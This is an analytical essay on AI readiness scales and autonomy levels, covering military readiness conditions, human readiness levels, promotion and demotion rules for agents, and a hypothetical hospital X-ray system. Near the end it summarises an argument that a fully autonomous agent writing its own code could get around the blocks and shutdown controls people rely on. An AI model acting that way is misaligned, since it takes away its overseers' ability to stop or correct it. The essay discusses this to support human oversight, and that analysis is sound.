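When a system is rated on two separate scales, somebody has to decide what to do if the ratings disagree. *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) sets a rule in advance for AI in national security. A system must meet a minimum standard on each of five conditions, however well it does on the others. The table gives the version in Browne and Bailey's 2025 paper on combat systems.

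| Condition | What the assessor has to find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Does the system keep to its commanders' intentions, the law and the rules of engagement? | A munition that circles in search of a target must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires |
| Justified confidence | Do tests in varied conditions give good reason to rely on it? | An error rate of 5% may be tolerable in a system that only gives advice, but not in one that controls a weapon |
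| Governance | Who is accountable for it, who monitors it, and can they shut it down? | The contract lets the military inspect and update the model |
| Data readiness | Do the training and test data cover the conditions it will meet? | A drone's vision system trained only on summer images is not ready for winter |
| Human readiness | Do its users know its limits and when to step in? | Pilots fly training missions with an autonomous drone before they rely on it |

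Vasquez and colleagues report that the 2024 framework drew on interviews with defence experts, who thought NASA's scale was an ineffective measure for AI. They also report that in the case studies, commercially mature systems at NASA's level 9 scored as low as 1 on the new scale. Browne and colleagues describe the systems they graded as hypothetical, so the case studies show how far the two scales can diverge, but not how many real products would score a 1. The interviews are not evidence that the five conditions predict failures.

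Browne and Bailey don't say how high the minimum standards should be. They think a language model that made things up in 10% of trials would not be ready, but they leave the acceptable rate to the people responsible for each mission. They also concede that alignment is partly a value judgement and that governance can turn into box-ticking. People can't train properly on a system until it is nearly finished, so for human readiness Browne and Bailey would accept basic training for key staff before the first deployment, with more to follow.

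The minimum standards allow exceptions. If the need is urgent, commanders may deploy a system that only partly meets one condition, provided they know about the shortfall and have a plan for dealing with it. A low score on alignment or confidence could still stop the deployment. Allowing exceptions is probably realistic about how armies behave, but it gives a lot of power to whoever grants them. Browne and Bailey want an independent team to do the assessment, because developers tend to be optimistic about their own work.

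### Human Readiness Levels

Human readiness already has its own detailed scale. *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)* (Steelman and Handley, 2021) describes an American standard with nine levels, modelled on NASA's, for grading whether people can use a technology safely and effectively. At levels 1 to 3, developers study the future users and write requirements based on what they learn. At levels 4 to 6, users try increasingly realistic prototypes. At levels 7 to 9, they use the real system in real operations, and the developers monitor how well people and the system perform together.

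*Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) adapts the scale to machine learning by requiring a system to pass both a technical test and a social test at each level before advancing. The paper's example is a model that ranks repair jobs from records of equipment failures. Engineers, technicians and managers currently interpret these records differently, so the order of repairs depends on who reads them.

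At level 1, the developers identify the records the model will need (the technical test) and study how different staff interpret them (the social test). At level 3, they choose candidate models and decide how to tell staff that a repair is urgent. At level 5, they compare the model's rankings with those of experts, and staff use the model's rankings in simulated work. At level 7, they measure false alarms and missed faults on live records, and maintenance staff try the finished system on everything from routine jobs to emergencies. Audits for privacy and fairness continue at level 9, partly because a model can gradually neglect older equipment as its data changes.

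For the hospital's X-ray system under supervision, the technical test might measure how often the drafts are right, and the social test how often radiologists notice errors in them. The hospital could run the social test by mixing some deliberately faulty drafts into a practice session. If radiologists missed half of them, their review would provide less protection than the hospital had assumed in its staffing plan, however accurate the model was.

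The repair example shows how to apply the scale but doesn't test whether the scale works. Yalim and Handley acknowledge there is still no robust evidence that it reduces errors or saves money. Some of the social tests, such as whether a model is "appropriately" understandable, also lack a standard measure. They would repeat the assessment after every significant update, but admit that deciding which updates are significant is subjective.

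### Capping the tested level

Vasquez and colleagues combine testing and data in a single number, the unified AI Readiness Level. (Browne and colleagues also call their scale the AI Readiness Level, but the two scales have different rules, and a 1 on one doesn't correspond to a 1 on the other.) The grade starts from the most realistic setting in which the system has worked, from 1 for an idea without experiments to 9 for sustained operation with monitoring and maintenance. Known gaps can then lower it:

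final level = min(ℓ, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, c₅, c₆, ρ)

Here ℓ is the level shown by testing. Each c is a cap for one possible gap: a vague definition of the task, missing data, poor data quality, unclear legal rights to the data, missing expert knowledge, and an unsuitable or poorly evaluated algorithm. A cap is 9 if the assessor knows of no gap, and 6 or 4 if there is one, depending on how serious it is. The last term, ρ, is 7 if the system is in a regulated field and its makers don't state that it is certified, and 9 otherwise.

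Suppose the X-ray system has run silently on live images at the hospital, which counts as level 7 on this scale. It has no certification yet, so ρ is also 7. Its documents admit that the supplier is unsure whether it had the right to train on some of the patient images, so the legal cap, c₄, is 4. There are no other known gaps:

final level = min(7, 9, 9, 9, 4, 9, 9, 7) = 4

Level 4 normally means that the parts work together in a controlled environment, so the grade is now lower than the testing alone would justify. If lawyers settle the question of rights, the grade rises to 7 immediately, with no change to the model. To reach level 8, the supplier would then need both certification and the remaining tests. The grade makes sense as a warning not to go further yet, but the hospital needs to see which cap caused it to know whether it needs an engineer or a lawyer.

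A more worrying problem is that missing information doesn't lower the grade. Vasquez and colleagues designed the scale for grading written descriptions, and it applies no cap for a subject that the description doesn't mention. If the supplier's documents had never mentioned rights to the images, the X-ray system would have scored 7. A supplier that admits a doubt therefore does worse than one that leaves it out. The rule has a sensible purpose, because language models asked to assess everything at once tend to invent gaps when a text simply doesn't mention a subject. But a hospital can ask the supplier for proof of its rights to the images and hold the grade down until it gets an answer.

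### Whether assessors agree

All these schemes depend on somebody's judgement. Vasquez and colleagues say that panels of specialists are slow and prone to inconsistency, but they don't measure how often two panels agree about the same system. Their figures are about language models.

Vasquez and colleagues built a panel from several copies of one model. One copy estimates the tested level, and six others each look for a single kind of gap, without seeing each other's answers. An ordinary program takes the minimum. A final copy, the "chief", reviews the result and can lower it but not raise it. They tried the panel on ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican institution. For comparison, they had the same model grade each thesis in a single pass, using three scales.

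| Scale | Assessor | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's original | Single pass | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| The AI Watch version | Single pass | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| Unified AI Readiness Level | Single pass | 4.7 | 3–5 |
| Unified AI Readiness Level | Panel | 4.5 | 3–5 |

Using the AI Watch version, the model rated six of the ten theses at level 7, which means a prototype in its real environment. One of the six, from 2009, had reconstructed the shape of a single object with a real camera. The model rated it 7 even though its explanation described one object as little evidence.

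On the unified scale, the panel and the single pass agreed on eight theses and differed by one level on the other two. For one of those two, a thesis on detecting tomatoes, the copy responsible for data quality quoted a sentence stating that the real validation images were unevenly divided between classes, and capped the grade at 4. The single pass had missed this and given the thesis a 5. The chief never lowered a grade. The panel took about 131 seconds per thesis, compared with 22 for the single pass.

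The tomato thesis shows that a model given one narrow job can find a problem that it misses when it does everything at once. No experts graded the theses, so the test can't show that the panel's grades are more accurate. The lower grades are plausible, since student projects rarely get near deployment, but a panel that was too harsh would also produce them. Every grade also came from the same model, run once, so the agreement is weak evidence of what independent assessors would do.

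An earlier assistant was compared with experts. Vasquez and colleagues report that Juan Betancourt and colleagues trained language models to estimate NASA levels through conversation and tried the assistant on eight real prototypes. It matched the experts exactly on four, came within one level on three, and was further off on one. With a sample this small, a 95% confidence interval for the exact-match rate runs from about 16% to 84%, so the assistant could be poor or very good.

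Even a much larger sample could mislead if most of the grades were in the middle of the scale. Someone who gave all ten theses a "5" without reading them would have matched the panel exactly on six and come within one level on three more, about as well as the assistant did with its prototypes. The eight prototypes may have been more varied than the theses. Still, a convincing study would need several experts to separately grade systems from across the whole scale, and would have to show that an assessor did better than someone who gave every system the same middle grade.

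### Minimum or average

Taking the minimum makes sense when nothing can make up for a gap. Suppose a military system scores 9 on four of the five conditions and 1 on alignment. Its average of 7.4 makes it look nearly finished, but no amount of operator training makes it acceptable for a munition to ignore a ceasefire. The X-ray system's legal problem is similar, because greater accuracy wouldn't give the supplier a right to the images.

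Other gaps can be offset. A radiologist who carefully checks every draft can make up for a model that is weak on one rare disease, and a strict minimum would hold that system back even if the combination were safe. The hospital could instead set a separate minimum for each operating stage, so that the weakness might be acceptable while a radiologist reads every report but disqualifying once reports go straight to the ward.

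A minimum is also sensitive to assessors' mistakes. If six assessors each have a 5% chance of wrongly imposing a cap, and their mistakes are independent, about 26% of sound systems will get at least one undeserved cap. One mistaken 4 in place of a 9 would lower an average of six scores by less than a level. Vasquez and colleagues reduce this risk by making the model quote the passage that justifies each cap, so that a person can check it.

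Whichever rule the hospital chooses for combining the scores, it should keep the separate scores too. MITRE has project teams compare five parallel readiness scales to find the bottleneck, which is more useful for planning than a combined number. An average obscures the lowest score, and a minimum gives that score without identifying which scale it came from.

### The cost of the extra checks

The separate scores take a lot of work to produce. Browne and Bailey expect that justified confidence alone may require thousands of simulated missions. They suggest a lighter assessment for low-risk uses, such as some logistics software, and the full process for autonomous weapons. Yalim and Handley warn that their paired tests require experts in both AI and human behaviour and may cost too much for small organisations.

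Newton and Greenberg use a case study at a national laboratory to make the economic argument for Human Readiness Levels. They say that leaving people out of readiness assessments can also lead to added expense, late delivery, system failure and, in the most dangerous systems, deaths. A single case study can show that such losses happen, but not how often the extra checks would prevent them. A rare failure in a weapon or a medical system may be bad enough to justify the expense of the checks without better figures, but the argument is weaker for a program that ranks repair jobs.

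The hospital can keep its own costs down by starting with cheap checks that could end the project. Asking the supplier for proof of its rights to the training images might take only a few letters. Testing whether radiologists notice faulty drafts would take hours of their time, so it should wait until the supplier has answered.

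## Granting autonomy one task at a time

If a hospital grades an X-ray system by its weakest part, radiologists may have to check thousands of easy films because the model does badly on one rare disease. The hospital could instead assign a separate stage to each task. Radiologists might let the system report clear films of healthy lungs on its own, keep checking every film that shows disease, and withdraw permission for either task if results got worse.

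The argument for granting autonomy by task is that "reading chest X-rays" is a bundle of tasks, which differ in difficulty and in how much harm a mistake does. A single grade for the bundle will be too generous for some tasks or too strict for others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* similarly argues that a security tester's autonomy should be decided separately for attacks on an isolated copy of a system and attacks on the live one. A narrow permission is also easier to take back, because the hospital can keep using the system for other tasks.

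### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that the autonomy of an AI agent, a program that takes actions such as searching the web or running code, is a design choice separate from its capability. They define autonomy as how far an agent's developers intend it to work without its user. A very capable agent that has to ask before each step therefore has less autonomy than a program that can use only a calculator but runs all day unattended.

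In their example, only the user's role changes. The agent keeps the same model and tools, and the request is always to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it |
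| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks for advice, and the user can request changes but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent comes to the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants to do something that requires approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only read its log or shut it off |

Level 5 is close to full autonomy as defined earlier, because a person can use the off-switch to stop the agent but not to finish the job in its place.

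Feng and colleagues would have an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may run with a particular set of tools in a particular setting. If the developer gave the agent a new tool, such as one that can alter a database, the certificate would lapse until the body reviewed the agent again, though the review might be quicker for a minor change. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the agents that companies build for themselves, has adopted the five roles and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels.

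They also propose a test for finding an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at Level 5. If it doesn't, the tester repeats the test, giving only approvals at first, then advice as well, and so on until the agent succeeds. This test fits awkwardly with the main argument, because an agent might fail the unaided round either because its developers built it to wait for permission or because it isn't good enough to manage alone. The tester can't tell which from the success rate alone.

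The main argument still seems right. Developers can give a brilliant agent little autonomy, or a poor one a lot. This shows that capability doesn't determine an agent's level of autonomy, but it leaves open what evidence should determine it.

### Approval, veto and undoing mistakes

Many arguments about human oversight depend on whether a person must approve each action or can only veto it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses this distinction to separate its approved and bounded levels. When the reviewer is away, work that needs approval stops, but work subject only to a veto continues, along with any mistakes in it.

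The paper's most important criterion for the highest permitted level is therefore reversibility, meaning whether people can undo an action and how quickly. For example, a security program may block a suspicious address without asking, provided the block expires automatically. It needs approval to cut a live computer off from the network, unless the team has tested an automatic way to restore the connection.

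The hospital can correct an X-ray report, but it can't undo what a doctor did after reading it. A veto would be useful only if each report were held for a while before release and a radiologist were checking the queue during that time. Routine outpatient films can wait an hour, but emergency department films often can't, so the same "normal" report might need approval in the emergency department.

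### The aviation and nuclear levels

Two safety regulators have their own numbered levels. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) set out the current wording of its levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists its levels in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027.

| Level | EASA | NRC |
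|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Non-decisional information automation": gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | "AI not used" |
| 1 | "AI augmentation and assistance": helps people find information, analyse it or decide | "Insight": helps with work that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control |
| 2 | "Human-AI cooperation or collaboration": decides or acts automatically under human oversight | "Collaboration": makes recommendations that could affect safety, which a person checks and carries out |
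| 3 | "Advanced automation": operates with limited or no real-time intervention by the user | "Operation": decides and operates under human oversight |
| 4 | No such level | "Fully autonomous": operates, controls and adapts without relying on human intervention or oversight |

The same level number means different things on the EASA and NRC scales. A Level 2 system can act under EASA's aviation scale but can only recommend under the NRC's nuclear scale. The NRC drops supervision at Level 4, while EASA drops it somewhere within Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent, according to an EASA (2026) notice about its draft guidance. Neither scale has a separate level for bounded autonomy.

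Both regulators look at what people use the system for. Under the NRC's wording, one program could be at Level 1 when it schedules office work and at Level 2 when it recommends a change to the reactor's controls. EASA suggests that a software tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but should be formally qualified if they rely on unverified output for safety-related work.

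The upper levels are still tentative. EASA's draft guidance on Level 3 was open for comment until August 2026, while the terms of reference for its new rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on guidance for Levels 1 and 2. The NRC calls its levels "notional", and *AI Characteristics for Regulatory Consideration* (Dennis, 2023) presented them to a public workshop as a starting point for discussion. Like the driving levels, they describe a division of work but don't specify what a system must do to move up.

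### The Digital Apprentice

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes those missing rules. Weber and Taneja work at Pheo, a company with an interest in the subject. Their framework treats an AI agent like a trainee who earns responsibility for one skill at a time. An agent might send appointment reminders by itself while a person still approves every letter it writes to a client.

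Each skill begins with an observation period, in which the agent watches a professional work for a set number of sessions and produces no output. Because there are no results to judge yet, the agent moves to the next stage once a person authorises it.

In the sandbox tier, the agent writes drafts in isolation and a supervisor reviews all of them. In the draft tier, its output is intended for real use, but a person approves each item before it takes effect. In the autonomous tier, the agent works under continuous automatic monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

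To promote a skill from the sandbox or the draft tier, Weber and Taneja divide its output into windows, each containing the same number of consecutive items. The correction rate of a window W is

ρ(W) = items in W that needed a human correction ÷ all items in W

If Wₜ is the latest window, the skill moves up a tier only when all of these hold:

- ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃): the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
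- ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ_corr: the rate is also at or below a fixed limit.
- At least a proportion p of the items in the window reach a minimum quality score. This applies only if the organisation has a validated automatic scorer.
- H_auth = 1: a person has recorded an authorisation.

The agent therefore can't promote itself, however good its figures are. Demotion is automatic. The skill drops back if the correction rate rises above a second limit, ρ_demote, or if the inputs become too unlike those the agent has previously processed. To regain its tier, the skill has to meet the promotion conditions again and get a new authorisation. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because a needless demotion adds some reviewing time, while a late one lets errors through.

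Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can result from either good work or a reviewer who has stopped reading. They recommend occasionally slipping in test items to check that the reviewer is still paying attention.

The formula has two other problems, which the paper doesn't discuss. The first is that an agent that makes no mistakes can never be promoted, because promotion requires its correction rate to fall and a rate of zero can't fall. This is easy to fix, for example by waiving that condition once the rate is very low. The second problem, which affects demotion, is more serious. People review only exceptions in the autonomous tier, so the correction rate could stay near zero even if quality fell. Unless somebody kept reviewing a random sample, the safeguard would depend mostly on the automatic scorer and the check for unfamiliar inputs.

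They ran a small pilot, but it didn't test the promotion rule. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, with one language model writing answers and another scoring them from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as whether the advice was practical. The average score was 0.717 when the writing model only looked things up in a collection of professional material, and 0.957 after the developers turned that material into explicit guidance on method and style. When the questions moved to a new topic, the average fell to 0.930 and the score for practical advice was only 0.770. Switching to a method that combines several candidate answers brought the average back to 0.957.

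These figures suggest that a monitor can spot a drop in one quality that the average mostly hides, which would help in deciding whether to demote a skill. They are weak evidence that the answers got better. The same model ranked the candidates and scored the answers, so some of the gain may come from picking answers that suit that model's scoring. Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals and present the pilot as an illustration. They report no skill moving up or down a tier, so their work doesn't yet show whether the rule promotes the right skills.

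### From benchmark to supervised use in a disaster

Angelidis and colleagues discuss the evidence in more detail in their October 2026 five-stage protocol for satellite-image agents. They adapt the five user roles to satellite-image work and give a different kind of evidence for each step.

| Stage | Setting | What the team measures | What the agent needs to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Benchmark | Prepared tasks, including some that the data cannot answer | Accuracy, consistency over repeated runs, willingness to decline, match between confidence and results, cost per correct answer | Stable consistency, and declining above the user's threshold |
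| 2. Replay | Past emergencies, with the images available at the time | Agreement with the maps that analysts delivered, soundness of the cited evidence, time taken | Results within the service's own quality tolerance |
| 3. Shadow | Live emergencies, with nothing released | Agreement with analysts, useful refusals, analysts' time saved | Results that hold across types of event |
| 4. Supervised | Output goes through normal quality control | Share of products rejected, effort spent correcting them | Few rejections over a set period |
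| 5. Conditional | Low-consequence sub-tasks only | Continuous monitoring for drift | Nothing further, and any drift ends the permission |

The replay stage uses public archives, which hold the dated requests, images and finished maps from earlier emergencies. It puts nobody at risk, but an agent that matches the old maps perfectly will repeat any mistakes the analysts made.

Someone checks the cited evidence by repeating the steps that produced it. For example, an agent that reports a flood covering 40 square kilometres must list the images, dates, tools and settings it used. The claim counts as sound if the same steps give the same area within the service's tolerance.

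Angelidis and colleagues leave the thresholds to the emergency service because the harm from a mistake depends on how the agent is used. Declining a request may delay the work by a few minutes, while a confident but wrong map can lead to deaths. A team sending boats to flooded streets should probably accept more refusals than an agency estimating crop damage a month later. A service that badly wants the agent could choose thresholds the agent already meets, so it would do better to write them down before it sees any results.

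No agent had formally passed even the first stage, because none of the twelve benchmarks they reviewed reported both the consistency measure and willingness to decline. They conclude that the evidence supports only the operator and collaborator roles for now, except for low-consequence jobs such as screening out cloudy images, which an agent might do without approval. The same agent could therefore screen images on its own while an analyst edits all of its flood maps.

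### Eight successes in a row

The first stage measures consistency with pass^k, the chance that k attempts at a task all succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that includes agents serving retail and airline customers, introduced it in contrast to the older pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can run tests on ten attempts and keep one that works. But if an agent gets a customer's refund wrong, it doesn't help the customer that other attempts would have succeeded.

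For a single task, if each attempt succeeds with probability θ and the attempts are independent, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, gives the formula

pass^k = θᵏ

An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). Its pass@8, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts, is above 99.99%, so the same agent can look unreliable or nearly perfect depending on the measure.

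In practice testers don't know θ. They run the task n times, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes:

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 2, the formula gives 28 ÷ 45, or about 62%. If testers do only five runs and set k at 5, each task scores either 1 or 0, so they need to average over many tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that earlier attempts must leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. For example, if a booking agent takes the last seat on its first attempt, no seat is left for its second.

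Pass^k also helps show whether granting permission task by task would be useful. Suppose two agents both succeed 90% of the time on average. One succeeds 90% of the time on every task, so its average pass^8 is 43%. The other always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, so its average pass^8 is 90%. A manager can let the second agent do the nine tasks alone and give the tenth to a person, but no group of tasks is safe to hand to the first agent, because it fails 10% of the time on every task.

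If the hospital's X-ray system, like many image models, always gives the same answer for the same film, the hospital learns less from repeated runs and needs to test the system on different films.

### A promotion and a demotion

The hospital could apply the Digital Apprentice rule to one task, issuing a "normal" report for an adult film from scanner Type A or B. All figures are invented. The task is in the draft tier, so a radiologist approves every report. The hospital uses windows of 500 reports and sets the limit for promotion at 1%.

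In four successive windows, radiologists correct 15, 11, 7 and 4 reports, or 3.0%, 2.2%, 1.4% and 0.8%. The latest correction rate is below both the limit and the rate three windows earlier. The hospital has no validated scorer, so it skips that condition. It has also mixed 40 deliberately faulty drafts into the queue, which it leaves out of the correction rate. Radiologists caught 38 of them, so they are unlikely to have stopped reading.

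The head of radiology should still look at the last four corrections before signing, because the formula counts a clumsy phrase and a missed tumour equally. Four missed tumours would be a good reason to refuse. These corrections only concerned wording, so she signs. Normal reports now go straight to the treating doctor, while a radiologist still reviews every film on which the system finds something.

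Radiologists continue to audit one in five normal reports, chosen at random, or 100 of every 500. The hospital has set the limit for demotion at a 2% correction rate. Some months later, the maker of the Type B scanners updates their image-processing software, which makes faint shadows fainter. In the next audit, 3 of the 100 reports need correcting. The task immediately returns to the draft tier, and normal reports need approval again.

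Demotion protects only later patients. At an error rate of 3%, about 12 of the 400 unaudited reports are probably wrong too, and doctors have already acted on them. Radiologists need to reread the films for all 400, starting with those from Type B.

An audit of 100 reports will also give false alarms. If the true error rate were a harmless 1%, about 8% of audits would still find three or more errors. The hospital might accept these false alarms so that it can react quickly. It could also treat the two scanner types as separate tasks, so that problems with Type B didn't affect Type A, but evidence would then accumulate more slowly for each task.

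### When one task depends on another

Letting the system report "normal films" unsupervised has a deeper problem, because the system itself decides which films are normal. If it misses a tumour, it labels the film normal and the report goes to the ward without review. The decision to hand over this task therefore depends less on how well the system words its reports on healthy lungs than on how well it detects disease, which is the task the hospital meant to keep under supervision.

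Tasks that follow one another cause a similar difficulty. While people approve every step, they correct the output of one step before the next step uses it. The later step's good record is therefore based on corrected inputs, which it no longer receives once the earlier step runs alone. Some of the benchmark results that Angelidis and colleagues collected suggest that this matters. On a test of questions about maps, all eleven agents did worse when they had to fetch the information themselves than when the testers supplied it. The average drop was 16.5 percentage points.

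An agent that handles individual steps well can also still fail at the whole task. On another benchmark, GPT-4o, now an old model, chose the right tool at 68% of steps but got under 10% of final answers right on ordinary optical images. On a third benchmark, about disasters, the most common error was passing a tool the wrong result from an earlier step. When the testers told three agents the correct order of tools, the agents followed it much more often, but their final accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points.

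Longer jobs give these faults more chances to occur. On the disaster benchmark, the best of five agents trailed an expert's sequence of steps by 7 points on jobs with two or three tool calls, and by 56 points on jobs with eleven or more. The gap didn't grow smoothly in between, and long jobs may be harder for reasons other than length. Even so, a manager who promoted an agent for its record on short jobs would have had little idea how it would do on long ones.

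An organisation should therefore test two linked tasks together, without corrections between them, before it lets both run alone. Permissions that are sensible separately can combine into a system that nobody would have approved. Feng and colleagues raise a related worry about systems of several agents. If all the agents are at Level 1, they will wait for instructions, and if all are at Level 5, people may find the whole system hard to steer or audit.

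Records from easy cases can be misleading even within a single task. The top agent on the disaster benchmark got 59% of tasks right among those that used only optical images, but 28% among those that also needed map data such as roads and building outlines. An average over both kinds would mostly reflect which kind came up more often. Angelidis and colleagues want testers to hold back whole disasters, not just individual images, so that an agent can't do well merely because it has seen other pictures of the same flood.

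For the X-ray system, the few hard cases are mixed in with many easy ones. If two patients in a window of 500 have a small tumour behind the heart, the system can miss both and still show a correction rate of 0.4%, well inside the limit. The hospital could collect old films of such tumours, test the system on them separately, and refuse the promotion if the system misses too many, whatever its overall correction rate.

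## Objections to autonomy levels and to full autonomy

Giving each X-ray task its own stage assumes that the hospital can divide the work into tasks and specify how much of each the machine should do. Some critics think this way of grading autonomy misdescribes the work. Others accept levels but object to the highest one. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report to the Pentagon from its outside advisers, urges the US military to use more autonomy and stop arguing about its levels. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) urges developers to adopt levels, partly so that people can recognise full autonomy, which it argues nobody should build.

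### Why the Defense Science Board rejected levels

The Board's task force reviewed many military studies of autonomy levels and concluded that they gave designers little help. Most seemed to rely on popular versions of a scale Thomas Sheridan created in early work for NASA. Sheridan's scale described how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment in a mission, but military planners turned it into a development plan, with each level as a milestone on the way to the next.

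The Defense Science Board objected that a mission involves many functions, several of them running at once, and that people and software can divide the work differently for each. A drone might hold its course automatically while an operator aims the camera and a commander decides whether to change the target. Ten minutes later, the software might be sorting the images while the operator flies by hand. Because the drone is at several levels at once and the mix keeps changing, no single level describes the mission.

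The Board also thought that the levels focused attention on the machine rather than the people working with it. Engineers added functions to reach a milestone and neglected the displays that would have shown operators what the software was doing. When something unexpected happened, the military had to compensate with extra staff. In one of the Board's examples, planners expected to fly 20 reconnaissance drone patrols, but demand grew to 85, around the clock, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. The example shows that "unmanned" aircraft can require many staff, but it is weak evidence against levels because the demand would have strained any design.

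The Board suggested replacing levels with three questions about each design: what it does for each kind of user, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander; how the division of work between people and software changes from take-off to landing; and what the design gives up for each gain. For example, software that finds the best plan in familiar conditions may cope badly with surprises. A designer can learn more from the answers than from a level number, but a buyer would find them harder to write into a contract or use to compare two drones.

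### People and machines that depend on each other

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) extended the Board's criticism in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They split autonomy into self-sufficiency, how well a machine can manage by itself, and self-directedness, how free it is from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. Their software could do a good deal alone, but failure would have been so costly that a large team of engineers directed them closely. A single scale of autonomy can't distinguish the mistake of giving a machine less freedom than it can handle from the mistake of giving it more. Separate grades for readiness and autonomy largely solve this problem.

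Bradshaw and colleagues' other main argument, which is harder to answer, is that help of any kind changes the job. Levels instead encourage people to think that work can pass from a person to a machine and otherwise stay the same. Once the hospital's X-ray system reports normal films by itself, the radiologist has to audit a sample of its reports and judge the doubtful films without having just seen the ordinary ones. In *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) similarly argue that automation does not reduce the need for staff and training, because operators have the extra work of monitoring it.

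Some work involves no handover. Bradshaw and colleagues mention analysts and software agents trying to make sense of a cyberattack as it unfolds. Suppose an analyst notices some odd logins and asks the software for similar ones. The software finds a cluster and connects it to a server the analyst hadn't considered. The analyst remembers that engineers were repairing that server overnight and tells the software, which re-ranks the other suspicious events. One of the new top results reminds the analyst of an earlier attack, and the search changes direction again.

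Within a minute or two, the analyst has directed the software, advised it and followed its lead. The closest role on the five-role scale for AI agents is "collaborator", but that role assumes the work can be divided. Here neither side could finish a task without the other's latest contribution. The label also doesn't distinguish pairs that work well together from pairs that don't, which is the difference a designer needs to know about.

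Bradshaw and colleagues also call full autonomy "barely possible". A thermostat can run a house's heating unattended, but it would fail outdoors in Antarctica. Even a Navy SEAL, whom most people would consider highly autonomous, depends on a team. This is a good argument against claims that a machine can work anywhere, but a weaker one against full autonomy within a stated domain, which is roughly what the thermostat has.

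### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face grade an agent by how much its underlying model controls what the program does. They collected claims about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news articles, sorted them under 14 values, such as privacy and fairness, and judged how the benefits and risks for each value change from level to level. The table gives their assessments for accuracy and safety.

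| Level | What the model decides | Accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Factual errors that people can easily check and fix | Clear limits, with full human oversight |
| Router | Which path the program takes | Wrong but reversible actions, with a clear record | Limited and well-defined risks |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Visible failures that may take an expert to fix | Tools may combine in unexpected, harmful ways |
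| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop | Errors that build on one another and get harder to spot | Interactions that nobody can predict or prevent |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Actions based on fictions that nobody can check or correct | No limit on harmful actions |

A more autonomous agent needs less guidance, so it can give more help and, if it is accurate, save more time. But Mitchell and colleagues find that the risks to privacy, safety and security grow as people give up control.

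Rising risk alone wouldn't justify banning the last level. Surgery also gets riskier as it gets more ambitious, and hospitals respond with stricter conditions. To justify a ban, Mitchell and colleagues also need to claim that the last level removes the means of control. At the first four levels, developers decide what code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs whatever code it likes might get around the block or the controls people would use to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues also need to claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit to outweigh this danger, since agents under partial control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

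The first claim is stronger, and it explains why they stop at the fifth level. The safety column doesn't explain this, because they say nobody can predict or prevent the dangerous interactions at the fourth level. The second claim doesn't fit well with their assessments, which list the complete automation of complex processes, and perhaps breakthroughs on environmental problems, as benefits of full autonomy. They may think agents under some control could provide the same benefits. This is plausible, but they don't test it, and their assessments are judgements.

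Opponents of full autonomy cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a good reason to want a person between a warning and a missile launch, but it doesn't show how often people catch such errors.

The scope of the ban that Mitchell and colleagues propose depends on which of their definitions applies. Their table of levels describes a fully autonomous agent as one that creates and runs new code, which programmers' AI assistants now do every day. Elsewhere they limit the term to systems that do this "beyond predefined constraints", so an assistant confined to an isolated computer would be allowed. The narrower definition makes more sense. Under either definition, the hospital's X-ray system is only a router, even with no radiologists present, because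 it chooses between releasing a report and holding it back. Mitchell and colleagues would presumably object to running it without radiologists, since they want people always to keep some control, but their argument about code doesn't apply.

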